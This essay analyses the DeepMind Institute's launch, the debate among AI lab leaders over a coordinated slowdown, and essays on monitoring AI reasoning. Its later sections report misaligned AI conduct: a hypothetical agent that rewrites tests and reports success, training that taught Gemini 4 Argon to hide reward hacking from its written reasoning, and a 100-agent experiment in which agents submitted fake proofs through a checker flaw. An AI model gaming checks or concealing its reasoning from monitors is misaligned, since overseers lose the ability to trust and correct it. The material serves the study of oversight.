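Legg was more reserved than Hassabis when he spoke to the *Financial Times* about the institute's launch. He said that AI's capabilities must not outrun safety controls, and called Amodei's idea "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", Constantin reported. Legg stopped short of endorsing the idea, whereas Hassabis had already called the direction correct. The difference may only be one of tone, since Legg was speaking to a newspaper on behalf of a new institute and had good reason not to announce a policy that Google had not adopted.

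### Hassabis's conditions for slowing down

In a 2025 interview with WIRED, Hassabis gave a reason for not pausing: "I don't think today's systems are posing any sort of existential risk" (Windows Central's *Google's DeepMind CEO lists 2 AGI existential risks to society*). This was a reasonable judgement of the models of the time, but it doesn't fully answer the case for a pause, which is meant to allow preparation before dangerous systems exist. Amodei has a better argument against an early pause. He wrote that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful AI, and compared the attempt to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are good enough to learn from, so the extra time would now be useful.

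By January 2026 Hassabis was more sympathetic to delay. Shortages of computer memory and other constraints were limiting how fast AI could grow, and he told Semafor that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast". Later that month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause to let regulation and society catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. He replied "I think so", according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright.

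In a joint session with Amodei at the same meeting, Hassabis said that "a bit of a slightly slower pace" might be good, so that society could get the change right, but "that would require some coordination". According to the World Economic Forum transcript, he also argued, as he would in his July essay, that people could solve the technical risks if racing did not cut short the time they had.

Amodei said he wished AGI would take longer, and the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, replied, "Well, you could just slow down." Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. At the end of the session, Hassabis said it would be "better for the world" if AGI took longer, and Minton Beddoes told the two men they could do something about that.

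Hassabis explained at Stanford a few months later why he thought one company couldn't do much. He said that AI companies were in a prisoners' dilemma, where each side gains by acting in its own interest even though everyone would be better off if nobody did. A company that takes longer to make a model safe falls behind one that doesn't, so all of them are under pressure to do less safety work. He called this a "race to the bottom", and according to McDowell's transcript, he thought it was urgent to change this, partly through government involvement. The table gives invented scores to two laboratories, with a higher score meaning a better result.

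| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory waits | 3 each | 1 for the laboratory, 4 for the rival |
| Laboratory releases early | 4 for the laboratory, 1 for the rival | 2 each |

If the rival waits, the laboratory scores 4 by releasing early and 3 by waiting. If the rival releases early, the laboratory scores 2 by also releasing early and 1 by waiting. Releasing early is better for it in both cases. The rival reasons in the same way, so both score 2 when they could have scored 3 by waiting. If a regulator fined each early release 2 points, waiting would be better in both cases.

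Hassabis's answer to Chang doesn't quite fit this table. He said he would support a pause if every rival agreed to wait, but in a true prisoners' dilemma that is the best time to press ahead. If he meant it, releasing early while the rival waits is worth less than 3 to him, perhaps 2.5. He would then want to wait if he trusted his rivals to wait, and to release early if he didn't. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It is easier to escape than a prisoners' dilemma because each side needs only reliable evidence that the others are waiting. Amodei's outside evaluators could supply some of that evidence. Google's shareholders, however, might value winning more than Hassabis does.

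After 12 September, Hassabis's condition was closer to being met than ever, since the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's AI company had all endorsed a slower pace. But it was not fully met, because Chang's question had covered the whole world and Berkowitz saw no similar shift in China. He has not said how many companies would have to join, or what proof he would need that they had slowed down.

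Under the proposal in his July essay, the standards body could coordinate a slowdown, which Semafor described as potentially "a mandated pause". But *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) reports that he told *The Wall Street Journal* in an October interview that it was completely wrong to regulate something people did not yet fully understand, and that bad regulation would do more harm than none. This wording is translated from Chinese, so his exact words are uncertain. The remark seems to conflict with his call in Dublin that month for a certification process. The most likely explanation is that he opposes detailed laws that would soon be out of date and wants rules that experts can revise quickly, as he had argued at Stanford.

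### The argument for staying in the race

Amodei set out the case for building AI while warning about it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which he published on 30 November. Hassabis shares much of his reasoning, though he has not presented it as a single argument. It has three premises:

1. Other people will build AGI whether or not a careful laboratory does.
2. A careful laboratory at the front makes the outcome safer than it would otherwise be.
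3. The benefits of AGI are large enough to justify the risk that remains.

The first premise is strong today. If Google DeepMind closed, its American and Chinese rivals would carry on and probably hire many of its researchers. The premise was much weaker in 2010, when Hassabis co-founded DeepMind with a business plan that confused investors. The company's success gave others a reason to compete. Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly as a counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before. A laboratory that joins the race because it expects others to build AGI anyway can therefore make it more likely that they will.

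Even now, the premise shows only that others would build AGI eventually. They might take longer without a strong competitor, and Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field".

For the second premise, Amodei relies on what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Publishing safety research can also help, because competitors can adopt it. In a related argument, Hassabis expects customers to prefer companies that can guarantee how their AI behaves.

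These are plausible ways for one company to improve others, but the evidence comes mainly from Amodei's account of his own company. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, saw the competition very differently and accused them of "gambling with our lives". Hassabis's description of a race to the bottom also counts against this idea. If speed gives a company a big advantage, a careful laboratory has to rush its safety work or fall behind.

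A calculation can illustrate what the two sides disagree about. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if the careful laboratory stays out. If it joins and takes the lead, its influence cuts the chance to 6%. If it joins and fails to lead, it mostly adds to the competition, and the chance rises to 12%. Joining would then reduce the danger only if the laboratory had more than a one-in-three chance of leading. If failing to lead would raise the chance of a catastrophe to 18% instead, the laboratory would need more than a two-in-three chance of leading.

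Amodei thinks a company has some good influence even when it isn't leading, which would make joining easier to justify. But he accepts that a leading company has more. This is a problem for Google in particular, because in the summer of 2026 it was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. A company in that position has less influence over its rivals' standards and more reason to hurry.

The third premise depends on benefits that both men feel strongly about. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Hassabis said at Stanford that he would be much more worried about disease, energy and climate change if something like AI were not coming. Any delay could seriously harm people who are ill now.

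However, Hassabis has described a way to get many of the benefits without a race. He told the Stanford audience that, ideally, scientists would have built AGI together in something like CERN, the international physics laboratory near Geneva. They would have checked each step before taking the next, and AGI might have arrived ten years later. In the meantime, they would have used parts of the technology to make specialised systems like AlphaFold, which could help cure diseases without having all the abilities of a human mind.

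If he is right about this, the benefits are a good reason to build specialised systems quickly, but a much weaker reason to build AGI quickly. He could reply that AGI would solve problems no specialised system could, and that the magic wand does not exist. Those replies help explain why he is still in the race, but they don't make the race a good way to cure diseases.

The argument gives a careful laboratory a decent reason to exist while others are building AGI, but much less reason to go as fast as possible. Someone who accepts all three premises should still want a slowdown that applies to everyone, as Hassabis and Amodei both say they do.

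### How long a slowdown could last

Amodei thinks the American lead over China limits how much democratic countries can slow down. If American companies slowed down by more than their lead, he argues, Chinese projects would overtake them and seriously endanger national security. He also hopes that slowing down could give safety research "an extra year or two". These two statements are hard to reconcile unless the lead is long or China slows down too. In December 2025 Hassabis had put the lead at months. If it were six months, American companies could slow down by only six months unless China agreed to slow down too.

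One way to allow a longer slowdown is to increase the lead over China. Amodei argued in Davos for refusing to sell China advanced chips, so that the race would be mainly between companies like his and Hassabis's, which he was confident could work it out. Another way is to negotiate with China. In his November essay he welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, although that is far less than an agreement on how fast to develop AI.

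*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gave the view of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. It wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. It would have them resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then go as slowly as they could without losing.

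Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because it might let authoritarian states build AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how hard the safety problem is. If a year or two of extra work is enough, Amodei's plan comes close to providing it. If the work would take a decade, his plan allows far too little time, and the risk of a failed negotiation with China is easier to justify. Hassabis has called safety a "very tractable problem if we have the time and space", but he has not said how much time he means.

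Enforcement is another difficulty. At a *New York Times* DealBook panel in November, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause in training frontier models. Max Hodak, who runs a brain-implant company, replied that a ban on training would need "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026).

Hodak's objection is strongest against a permanent ban on all AI training, since small training runs are easy to hide. A pause limited to the largest models would be less intrusive, because developers train them in huge data centres that use a lot of electricity. Inspectors would have to watch only a few companies, much as Amodei's evaluators would. But more efficient methods will let developers train dangerous models with fewer chips, so inspections would have to widen if the pause lasted many years.

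### What Google has done since

On 29 September, Google and five other companies signed an AI safety accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the commitments were voluntary, though the administration was considering whether to give them legal force.

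The accord may make Google's work easier to check, and Amodei wrote that it recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but it is not an agreement to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Anthropic has gone further by starting to work with embedded evaluators, and in November Amodei proposed a law that would include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) has a section on Anthropic's voluntary actions and another on OpenAI's wish to slow down, but none on Google. Google is working with both companies on the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, but it is not known to have promised to develop or release models more slowly. Reports at the time linked the late arrival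 of Gemini 3.5 Pro in the summer to trouble inside the laboratory, so the delay is not evidence of caution.

Any such promise would have to come from Pichai or Kavukcuoglu, who now decide how fast Google builds its models. Kavukcuoglu gave The Information his first interview since taking over in October. The publication advertised it as a conversation about how Google was carrying out its AI strategy and when autonomous systems would arrive.

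## How the launch essay describes the institute's role

Hassabis no longer decides how fast Google builds its models, but he is one of the three directors of the DeepMind Institute. He, Legg and Manyika explained its purpose in *Introducing the DeepMind Institute*, the essay that launched it on 16 September 2026. Constantin reported that they called this "a critical moment" for building AGI safely and ensuring that its benefits "far outweigh any risks".

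### The claim that AGI is close

The directors admit that current systems fail at some basic tasks, but write that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon", without giving a date. In October, Hassabis said that AGI was two to three years away, and for more than a decade Legg has given roughly even odds of human-level AI by 2028.

Their prediction is bolder than it sounds, because their strict definition of AGI would require developers to close every gap, including the lack of consistency and creativity that the directors acknowledge. Consistency is fairly easy to check by giving a model thousands of similar problems and counting its failures. But there is no agreed test for creativity, so people could still disagree about whether that gap had closed long after the directors thought it had.

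Fortune (2025) noted that many computer and cognitive scientists doubted that current methods could produce AGI. One of them, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has written that today's AI, which is based on large language models, can't match human intelligence across all domains. Models have improved enormously since then, but progress in many domains doesn't settle whether they can match humans in all of them. The institute would still have a purpose if Marcus were right, because a system that can break into a power station is dangerous even if it falls short of humans in other domains.

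If the directors are right about the gaps, Hassabis's timetable for AGI leaves little time for the broad debate they want. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, more than three years after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. If a law that began with the September 2026 essay took as long, it would come into force around the end of 2029, at the very end of the period in which Hassabis expects AGI.

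### The risks and the benefits

The directors name cybersecurity and biological risks as current concerns, and add "the potential for loss of control in future self-improving systems". Hassabis usually names the same dangers, but in July, two months before he signed the essay, he wrote that biological threats "may soon emerge". He may have seen new evidence since then, or his co-authors may have chosen the wording. The small change may also mean very little, since people can be concerned now about a threat that has not yet arrived.

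The launch essay places loss of control in the future, which is reasonable if it means a system that nobody can stop. But AI agents had already broken out of their tests that summer, and they didn't need to improve themselves to do it. The word "potential" also makes self-improving systems sound like something that might simply happen, when companies are working towards them. Constantin pointed out that in August a Google DeepMind executive had linked spending on AI to machines that improve themselves. Companies choose how hard to pursue such systems, so they could choose to pursue them more slowly.

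The aim that benefits should "far outweigh any risks" could allow a gamble that many people would refuse. Suppose AGI prevented 6 million deaths a year for fifty years, or 300 million in all, but carried a 1% chance of killing everyone alive. The expected number of deaths would be 83 million, less than a third of the number prevented.

Aviation regulators require that a fault that would destroy an airliner occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, however useful the flight is. The phrase "far outweigh" sets no such limit on risk, so the directors' aim is compatible with a risk of disaster that an aviation regulator would never accept. A company could also meet the aim by increasing the benefits without reducing the danger.

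### Debate and consensus

According to Curi, the directors created the institute because they believed society needs "broad-based intellectual discussion and debate" before it can agree on a response to AGI. Google had expressed a similar wish well before the launch, in a statement about "gaining international consensus on how best to manage and deploy AI" that Fortune quoted in April 2025.

They also expect the institute's contributors to disagree and to change their minds as new evidence arrives. 24matins' *Google DeepMind lance un institut dédié aux enjeux de l’AGI* (2026) presented this as the main idea, describing a place where conflicting views could coexist.

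Publishing essays side by side does not by itself produce agreement, though a forum for disagreement can help people reach a consensus, because they may find that they disagree about less than they thought. To reach agreement at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, scientists draft a summary and government delegates approve it line by line. The institute is not known to have a comparable procedure, and so far it is more like a magazine than such a panel.

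Society also probably doesn't need a consensus before it acts. Governments made seat belts compulsory while many drivers still objected, and they could likewise require tests of frontier models. Waiting also has a drawback, because developers keep building while everyone else talks. Hassabis evidently doesn't think every decision has to wait, since he wanted his standards body running within months.

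### What the directors say separately

Hassabis signed the launch essay with Legg and Manyika, so he can fairly be held to its claims, but any particular phrase may have come from one of the other two. In his own name, he published a post that day about spurring discussion of AGI and a July essay on the standards body, which the institute republished.

When he changed jobs in August, Hassabis (2026) wrote on X that his new role would let him focus on long-term strategy and scientific breakthroughs, including work at Isomorphic to help cure disease. He did not mention public debate, although an Alphabet spokesperson told Reuters that he would work on AGI's effects on society. According to the summary of *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind, un groupe de réflexion*, the institute gives Hassabis a new platform for his campaign to prepare for AGI. That is a plausible explanation of why he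 joined, but it leaves out Legg, the managing editor.

In interviews about the launch, Legg and Manyika both stressed international cooperation. Manyika told Curi he didn't know how to think about safety "on a country-by-country basis", because everybody will use the technology. Legg said scientists form a global community, whether a breakthrough happens in China, Japan or the United States.

The Hassabis essay that the institute published at its launch proposes a body led by one country, which is somewhat at odds with Manyika's remark. Hassabis and Manyika might both accept an American body that other countries joined later. Legg was talking about the benefits of shared science, but dangerous methods spread across borders just as easily, so there is reason to doubt that American rules would be enough.

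### How the institute is organised

Legg is Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, and Manyika is Google's president of research, labs, technology and society. All three directors hold senior posts at Google or its parent company, and two of them co-founded DeepMind.

The DeepMind Institute describes itself on its home page as a platform "started by researchers from Google and Google DeepMind". Its website is part of DeepMind's and falls under Google's terms and privacy policy. The French report called it a think tank within the company, which is more accurate than "institute", since many readers associate that word with a university or a charity.

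People outside Google can write for it, but Google employees have written or co-written many of its essays so far. The site opened with the directors' own essay and four others, and has since added at least three. Of these eight, at least four have authors who work at Google, and at least three have a director as an author. In the September essay, for example, the lead author, Bratton, is a visiting researcher at Google, and Manyika is a co-author. A managing editor would find it awkward to reject an essay by a fellow director, especially one he had founded a company with.

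Reporters gave slightly different lists of the opening essays. Curi included one on global access, while 24matins and InternetUA listed Hassabis's proposal instead. The home page at launch matched the list from 24matins and InternetUA, and an essay on sharing the benefits of AI globally appeared later.

The disclaimer calls the pieces "conversation starters" that "should not be read as Google's official view". This gives employees some freedom to recommend rules that Google's lawyers or salespeople would dislike. It also lets Google take credit for a thoughtful essay without having to follow its advice. For example, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who work on safety at Google DeepMind, argued for limits on AI reasoning that people can't read, but Google can still build systems that reason this way.

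The line between a personal view and company policy is not always clear. Hassabis's essay on the standards body carries the same disclaimer as the others, but by the time it appeared on the institute's site, Google was already working with OpenAI and Anthropic on a body based on his proposal.

Google is not known to have published the institute's budget, staff size or any rules protecting its editors from the company. There is also no sign that the institute has a say over when Google releases a model. None of the institute's directors runs model development.

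Other company-funded bodies have had more independence. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which rules on disputed posts, through a separate trust, and has promised to obey the board's rulings on individual posts. In 2016, DeepMind appointed an outside panel to review its health work and let the panel publish its criticisms. The panel ended after Google announced in 2018 that it was taking over the health business. Outside members can make a body more critical, but they can't stop the company from closing it.

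### What essays can do about a disaster

The French headline that used the "non-zero" phrase described the institute's purpose as preparing society for AGI. An essay can make a disaster less likely only if someone reads it and makes a different decision because of it in time.

Hassabis's July essay shows that this can happen. The White House was soon considering a similar plan, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a standards body. But the institute did not exist yet, and the essay owed its influence to Hassabis's position as chief executive of a leading laboratory. An unknown economist with an equally good idea would probably not get the same attention, so the institute might help such a writer more than it helps Hassabis.

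Debate is probably most useful for questions that voters ought to settle, such as how to support people who lose their jobs to AI. It is also the right way to decide how much risk is acceptable. Engineers may one day be able to estimate the chance that a system will escape its developers' control, but they can't test whether a cure for cancer is worth a 1% chance of catastrophe. The directors' phrase "far outweigh" leaves that question open.

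Essays can do much less about an attack or escape already under way. A water company needs engineers to repair its software, and an essay can at most persuade a government to pay them. Public discussion would not have uncovered Anthropic's January break-in any sooner, because only Anthropic had the records. Preventing loss of control depends mainly on how developers train a model, what they let it access and how closely they watch it.

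In December 2025, Hassabis argued that a non-zero risk calls for "significant resources and attention". The institute clearly provides some attention, but without a public budget, nobody outside Google can tell whether it represents significant resources. Money for essays is in any case a poor measure of what a laboratory spends on safety.

Most people will learn about the essays from short news reports, which can change the message. 24matins wrote that Hassabis's idea of a coordinated slowdown had gone beyond intentions and was already a "mode d’emploi" (instruction manual). This is too generous, because he has not explained what would trigger a slowdown or who would order it. InternetUA made a stranger mistake when it reported Amodei's call for the industry to "pace" frontier AI. It used a Ukrainian verb that means "to speed up", which made industry leaders appear to support faster development.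 The sentence just before it mentions a coordinated slowdown, so the mistake must have puzzled careful readers.

### Whether a company should host the debate

Allan Dafoe, who has led work on AI governance at Google DeepMind, argues that laboratories hold knowledge the public needs. His argument has a lot of merit, because developers see a model's abilities months before anyone else and know which safeguards failed in testing and which they never tried. If they kept quiet for fear of seeming self-interested, people who knew much less would dominate the debate. Researchers who build these systems can also explain what a worrying test result means, which a journalist or a member of parliament may find hard to judge.

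However, this is a better argument for releasing evidence than for publishing essays. Outsiders most need a laboratory's test results and accident records, and publishing Hassabis's opinions on testing through an institute doesn't make up for releasing a test report late. Google has not always released such information promptly. In August 2025 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over a delayed safety report on its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, according to the headline of an article by Nolan. Hassabis was chief executive at the time.

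Medicine handles the same problem sensibly. A drug company knows more about its new drug than anyone else, so regulators require its trial data and judge the drug for themselves. The company may also publish articles about the drug, but doctors know who paid for them. On this model, Google's researchers should write about AGI, and somebody else should have the power to demand the evidence.

The main worry about a company running the debate is that it can influence which questions people ask. The directors want to "ensure we build AGI safely", which assumes that somebody should build it. The institute did not present any of its four opening essays as a case against building it. Even if every author is honest, the collection could be lopsided, because the editors choose the subjects and the writers. Google also benefits commercially if people believe that AGI is near and that its own laboratory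 understands it best. The home page advertises "bold thinking on AGI from the lab that pioneered the field", wording that could also be used to market Gemini.

On the other hand, a company that wanted only good publicity would be unlikely to discuss loss of control. The opening essays also include proposals that could cost Google money, such as compulsory testing before release. These proposals are some evidence that the institute has aims beyond publicity, though Google's main rivals would face the same costs and Hassabis had already published the testing proposal elsewhere.

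The institute would give stronger evidence of its independence by publishing an essay with a demand directed only at Google. For example, outside researchers might argue that the company should hold back a particular Gemini model it was about to release. Readers would still see only the essays the editors had accepted. The institute could partly solve this by publishing its rules for choosing essays and letting rejected authors make the editors' reasons public.

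## What the institute has published about the danger

By early December 2026 the institute had published at least twelve pieces. Three are mainly about preventing a disaster, six are mainly about living in a world with AGI, and three deal with both. One or two could be grouped differently, but the institute has clearly published more about life with AGI than about preventing a disaster.

Cave (2026), the academic director of a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence, gives a reason for this emphasis in *Principles for a New Utopianism*. He thinks that averting an apocalypse is not enough and that people also need visions of a good society. Several other essays are about economics, including *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026). The latest essay, *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), considers four routes from AGI to superintelligence: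 larger models and more data, new technical approaches, better coordination between agents, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan had deliberately left out superintelligence.

| Date (2026) | Essay | Authors | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 September | Introducing the DeepMind Institute | Legg, Manyika and Hassabis | Both |
| 16 September | A framework for frontier AI and the dawning of a new age | Hassabis | Preventing a disaster |
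| 16 September | The case for reasoning transparency | Shah and Dragan | Preventing a disaster |
| 16 September | Economic policy for AGI | Jacobs and Imas | Living with AGI |
| 16 September | Principles for a new utopianism | Cave | Living with AGI |
| September | The case for global benefit from AI | Not confirmed | Living with AGI |
| 24 September | Artificial symbiotic intelligence | Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika | Both |
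| By late October | Cheaters and whistleblowers in the agent swarm | Not confirmed | Preventing a disaster |
| By late October | Bending the curve of discovery | Not confirmed | Living with AGI |
| By late October | What is work for? | Not confirmed | Living with AGI |
| 29 October | How and when does AGI transform the economy? | Imas, Koh and Legg | Living with AGI |
| 19 November | What comes after AGI? | Genewein | Both |

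None of the twelve is mainly about cyberattacks or biological weapons, although the directors named both as current concerns. Hassabis's July essay discusses them, but mostly as risks for a standards body to test for. The institute may have good reason to be careful, since a detailed essay on biological threats could help an attacker. It could still publish on defence, for example on how water companies should repair old software or how quickly a country could make a new vaccine.

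The essays on prevention have more to say about loss of control, especially about how people could notice that an AI system is misbehaving.

### Reading a model's reasoning

"The case for reasoning transparency", by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, is the institute's most direct contribution on the danger. Shah and Dragan want people to remain able to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. The summary on the DeepMind Institute's home page calls this text a window into the model's reasoning, which people can monitor for "scheming and deception".

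Reading the text can reveal deception because of how language models work. A model writes one word or part of a word at a time, drawing on everything it has written so far, and can do only a limited amount of calculation at each step. To solve a long problem, it usually has to write down intermediate results and come back to them, as a person does with long division on paper. A complicated plan to deceive someone also takes many steps, and if the model has to write them down, somebody can read them.

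Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to repair a program that fails its tests. The agent can't find the fault, so it rewrites the tests to accept the faulty program and reports that every test now passes. The report is true, but a developer who reads only that will think the program is fixed. The agent's chain of thought, however, may contain a sentence such as "I can't fix this, so I'll change the test." Models write too much for people to check it all, so a company can have a second model read the reasoning and alert someone when it finds a sentence like that.

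If the second model read the reasoning as the first one wrote it, it could in principle interrupt an attack such as Anthropic's January break-in.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) made a fuller case for such monitoring fourteen months before the institute opened. Dragan and Legg co-wrote the paper, and Shah was an adviser. It describes the method as promising but imperfect, since it misses some misbehaviour, as does every other known method of overseeing AI. It also warns that the method might be fragile, because developers could lose it through choices they made for other reasons.

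### How the reasoning can mislead

A model's written reasoning may leave out what led to its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave models a hint about the answer to a question. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the hint, it mentioned this in its reasoning only 25% of the time. That is a poor result, but using a hint takes very little thought, and a model would find it harder to carry out a long attack without writing any of it down.

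Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a page of brief posts on the forum LessWrong, Cheng (2026) pointed out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on CoTControl, which tests this ability. The test did not exist when Google released the model, so nobody knew about the ability at the time. A model that can keep a topic out of its reasoning when a user asks might also be able to keep out signs of misbehaviour, though it won't necessarily do so.

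Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reported on research suggesting that monitoring an AI's reasoning can fail when that reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. This is a serious limitation because a monitor needs the reasoning most when the action itself looks harmless. If an agent deletes a company's records, the missing records reveal the deletion regardless of what the agent wrote.

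A more basic problem is that future models may do much of their thinking without words. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model caused a dispute in September 2026 over "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. Such a model passes its internal calculations through the same layers several times before it writes the next word, so more of its work stays in numbers that people can't read directly.

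*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers said Astra reasoned less in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. This suggests that it is easier to agree with the paper's argument than to act on it. If hidden reasoning makes models better or cheaper, a company that gives it up alone may fall behind.

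### The Gemini 4 Argon report

Google discovered another way to lose the benefit of readable reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on 13 October, describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good score without properly doing the task, as the agent did when it rewrote the tests.

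During this kind of training, a grading program scores each attempt, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the grader deducts points when the reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Training can easily push it toward no longer mentioning them, because it then keeps the points the shortcuts earn.

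The figures come from a passage that Cheng quoted from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the frequency of words related to hacking fell by 61%, while features of the model's solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

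As a rough illustration, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end. About 11 of the first group and about 46 of the second would have been silent, roughly a fourfold increase. A developer who counted only suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, presumably from the grader, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the change. But the run with the penalty was small, and Google did not use it for any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

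Monitoring is still of some use, because the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, and a monitor may need to catch only one to alert the model's developers. If each shortcut had an independent 36.4% chance of going unmentioned, three in a row would go unmentioned about 5% of the time. That is somewhat reassuring about small, repeated misbehaviour, but much less so if a single hidden act could do great damage, or if a model that hides one shortcut tends to hide them all.

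Google gave the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Dragan co-wrote both this account and the institute's essay, an appeal to developers to protect a source of evidence. The account is probably the stronger argument for doing so, because the safety report includes figures for what happened when Google failed to. Publishing the mistake was also useful because outsiders could not have discovered it.

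### What developers could do

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers of frontier models consider how their decisions affect people's ability to monitor a model's reasoning. In a talk based on the paper, one of its two lead authors also urged developers to measure that ability and use the results when deciding how to train a model and whether to deploy it. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum asks companies to develop standard tests of how clear, coherent and faithful a model's reasoning is, and to publish the results in the document that accompanies each new model.

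Measurement would help because "readable" is vague. A company could truthfully call its model's reasoning readable even if it was much less informative than the previous model's. With a published score, customers and regulators could see the decline.

It is harder to decide how much capability a company should give up to keep the score high. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in AI must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. Companies are unlikely to follow that principle voluntarily if a rival can gain months by ignoring it. The standards body that Hassabis proposed in July could remove that advantage by requiring every frontier model to meet the same minimum score.

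### Cheating in a swarm of agents

The institute's essay "Cheaters and whistleblowers in the agent swarm" is very probably about an experiment that Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published on 3 September. They set 100 AI agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures, according to the technology site tbreak. The agents had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

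All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had the same core instructions, but each had a different scientific persona, according to Pixel Magazine's *Deepmind encheu uma sala com 100 agentes de IA* (2026). They could post on a public board, send private messages and use a shared library. The researchers told them that proofs had to be genuine and that any attempt to fool the checker would earn zero points. But the checker tested only whether the code was valid, not whether it proved the intended conjecture.

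The agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one of them, prover-theta, found that it could redefine the notation in a problem so that a protected assumption became false. In logic, anything follows from a false assumption, so the agent could "prove" any statement. It recorded the trick under the name "elegant_answer_hack", and the system put the accepted solutions in the shared library. Within 27 minutes, the agents had submitted fake proofs for all 34 remaining problems.

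The agents responded in four ways:

- About 9% actively used the trick.
- Another 5% began honestly but gave in to the competition.
- About 24% objected.
- The other 62% never noticed the trick and went on producing genuine work.

The rules encouraged cheating. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explained that each problem closed permanently once an agent had submitted a solution, so honest agents had fewer and fewer left to work on. One agent hesitated because cheaters were threatened with a zero, but it saw that nobody was enforcing the penalty and concluded that the threat was a bluff.

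The agents that objected had no instructions to report cheating. One, prover-rho, tested the flaw on its own copy of the checker and declined to use it. It then warned the others on the public board, filed a bug report and left the simulation. Others boycotted the work or asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheats. But skybrian pointed out on the discussion site Tildes, in *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, that nobody was reading the complaints.

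The headline figure of 14% is weak evidence of how often other groups of agents would cheat, because it comes from a single experiment in which the agents influenced one another through the library. Perhaps none of them would have cheated if prover-theta had missed the flaw, and the trick would have failed the first time if the checker had been better.

The findings about detection are more useful. The agents wrote about the trick openly in their notes and messages, so a person or a simple monitoring program could have found it within minutes. The same model scores highly at controlling its chain of thought, but here it made little effort to hide what it was doing. If its developers had trained it with penalties for words such as "hack", as happened by accident in the Gemini run, the agents might have cheated just as much but given the trick a less revealing name.

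### AGI as a society of agents

The experiment also fits Bratton and colleagues' argument that AGI may arrive as a society of agents. They point out that major changes in the history of life, from many-celled organisms to human culture, have been highly social, and they expect the next great increase in intelligence to be social too. The best agents today already divide work among several models, and a well-organised group can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter.

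In *Agent networks*, Neely (2026) quotes the view that a group's intelligence will lie in "the embedded rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms of the scaffold". The scaffold is the software that connects the models and assigns their work. In the mathematics experiment, all 100 agents used the same model, and the trick spread because of a weak checker, a shared library and a rule that closed each problem after one submission. The researchers could have prevented most of the cheating by changing those arrangements, without retraining the model.

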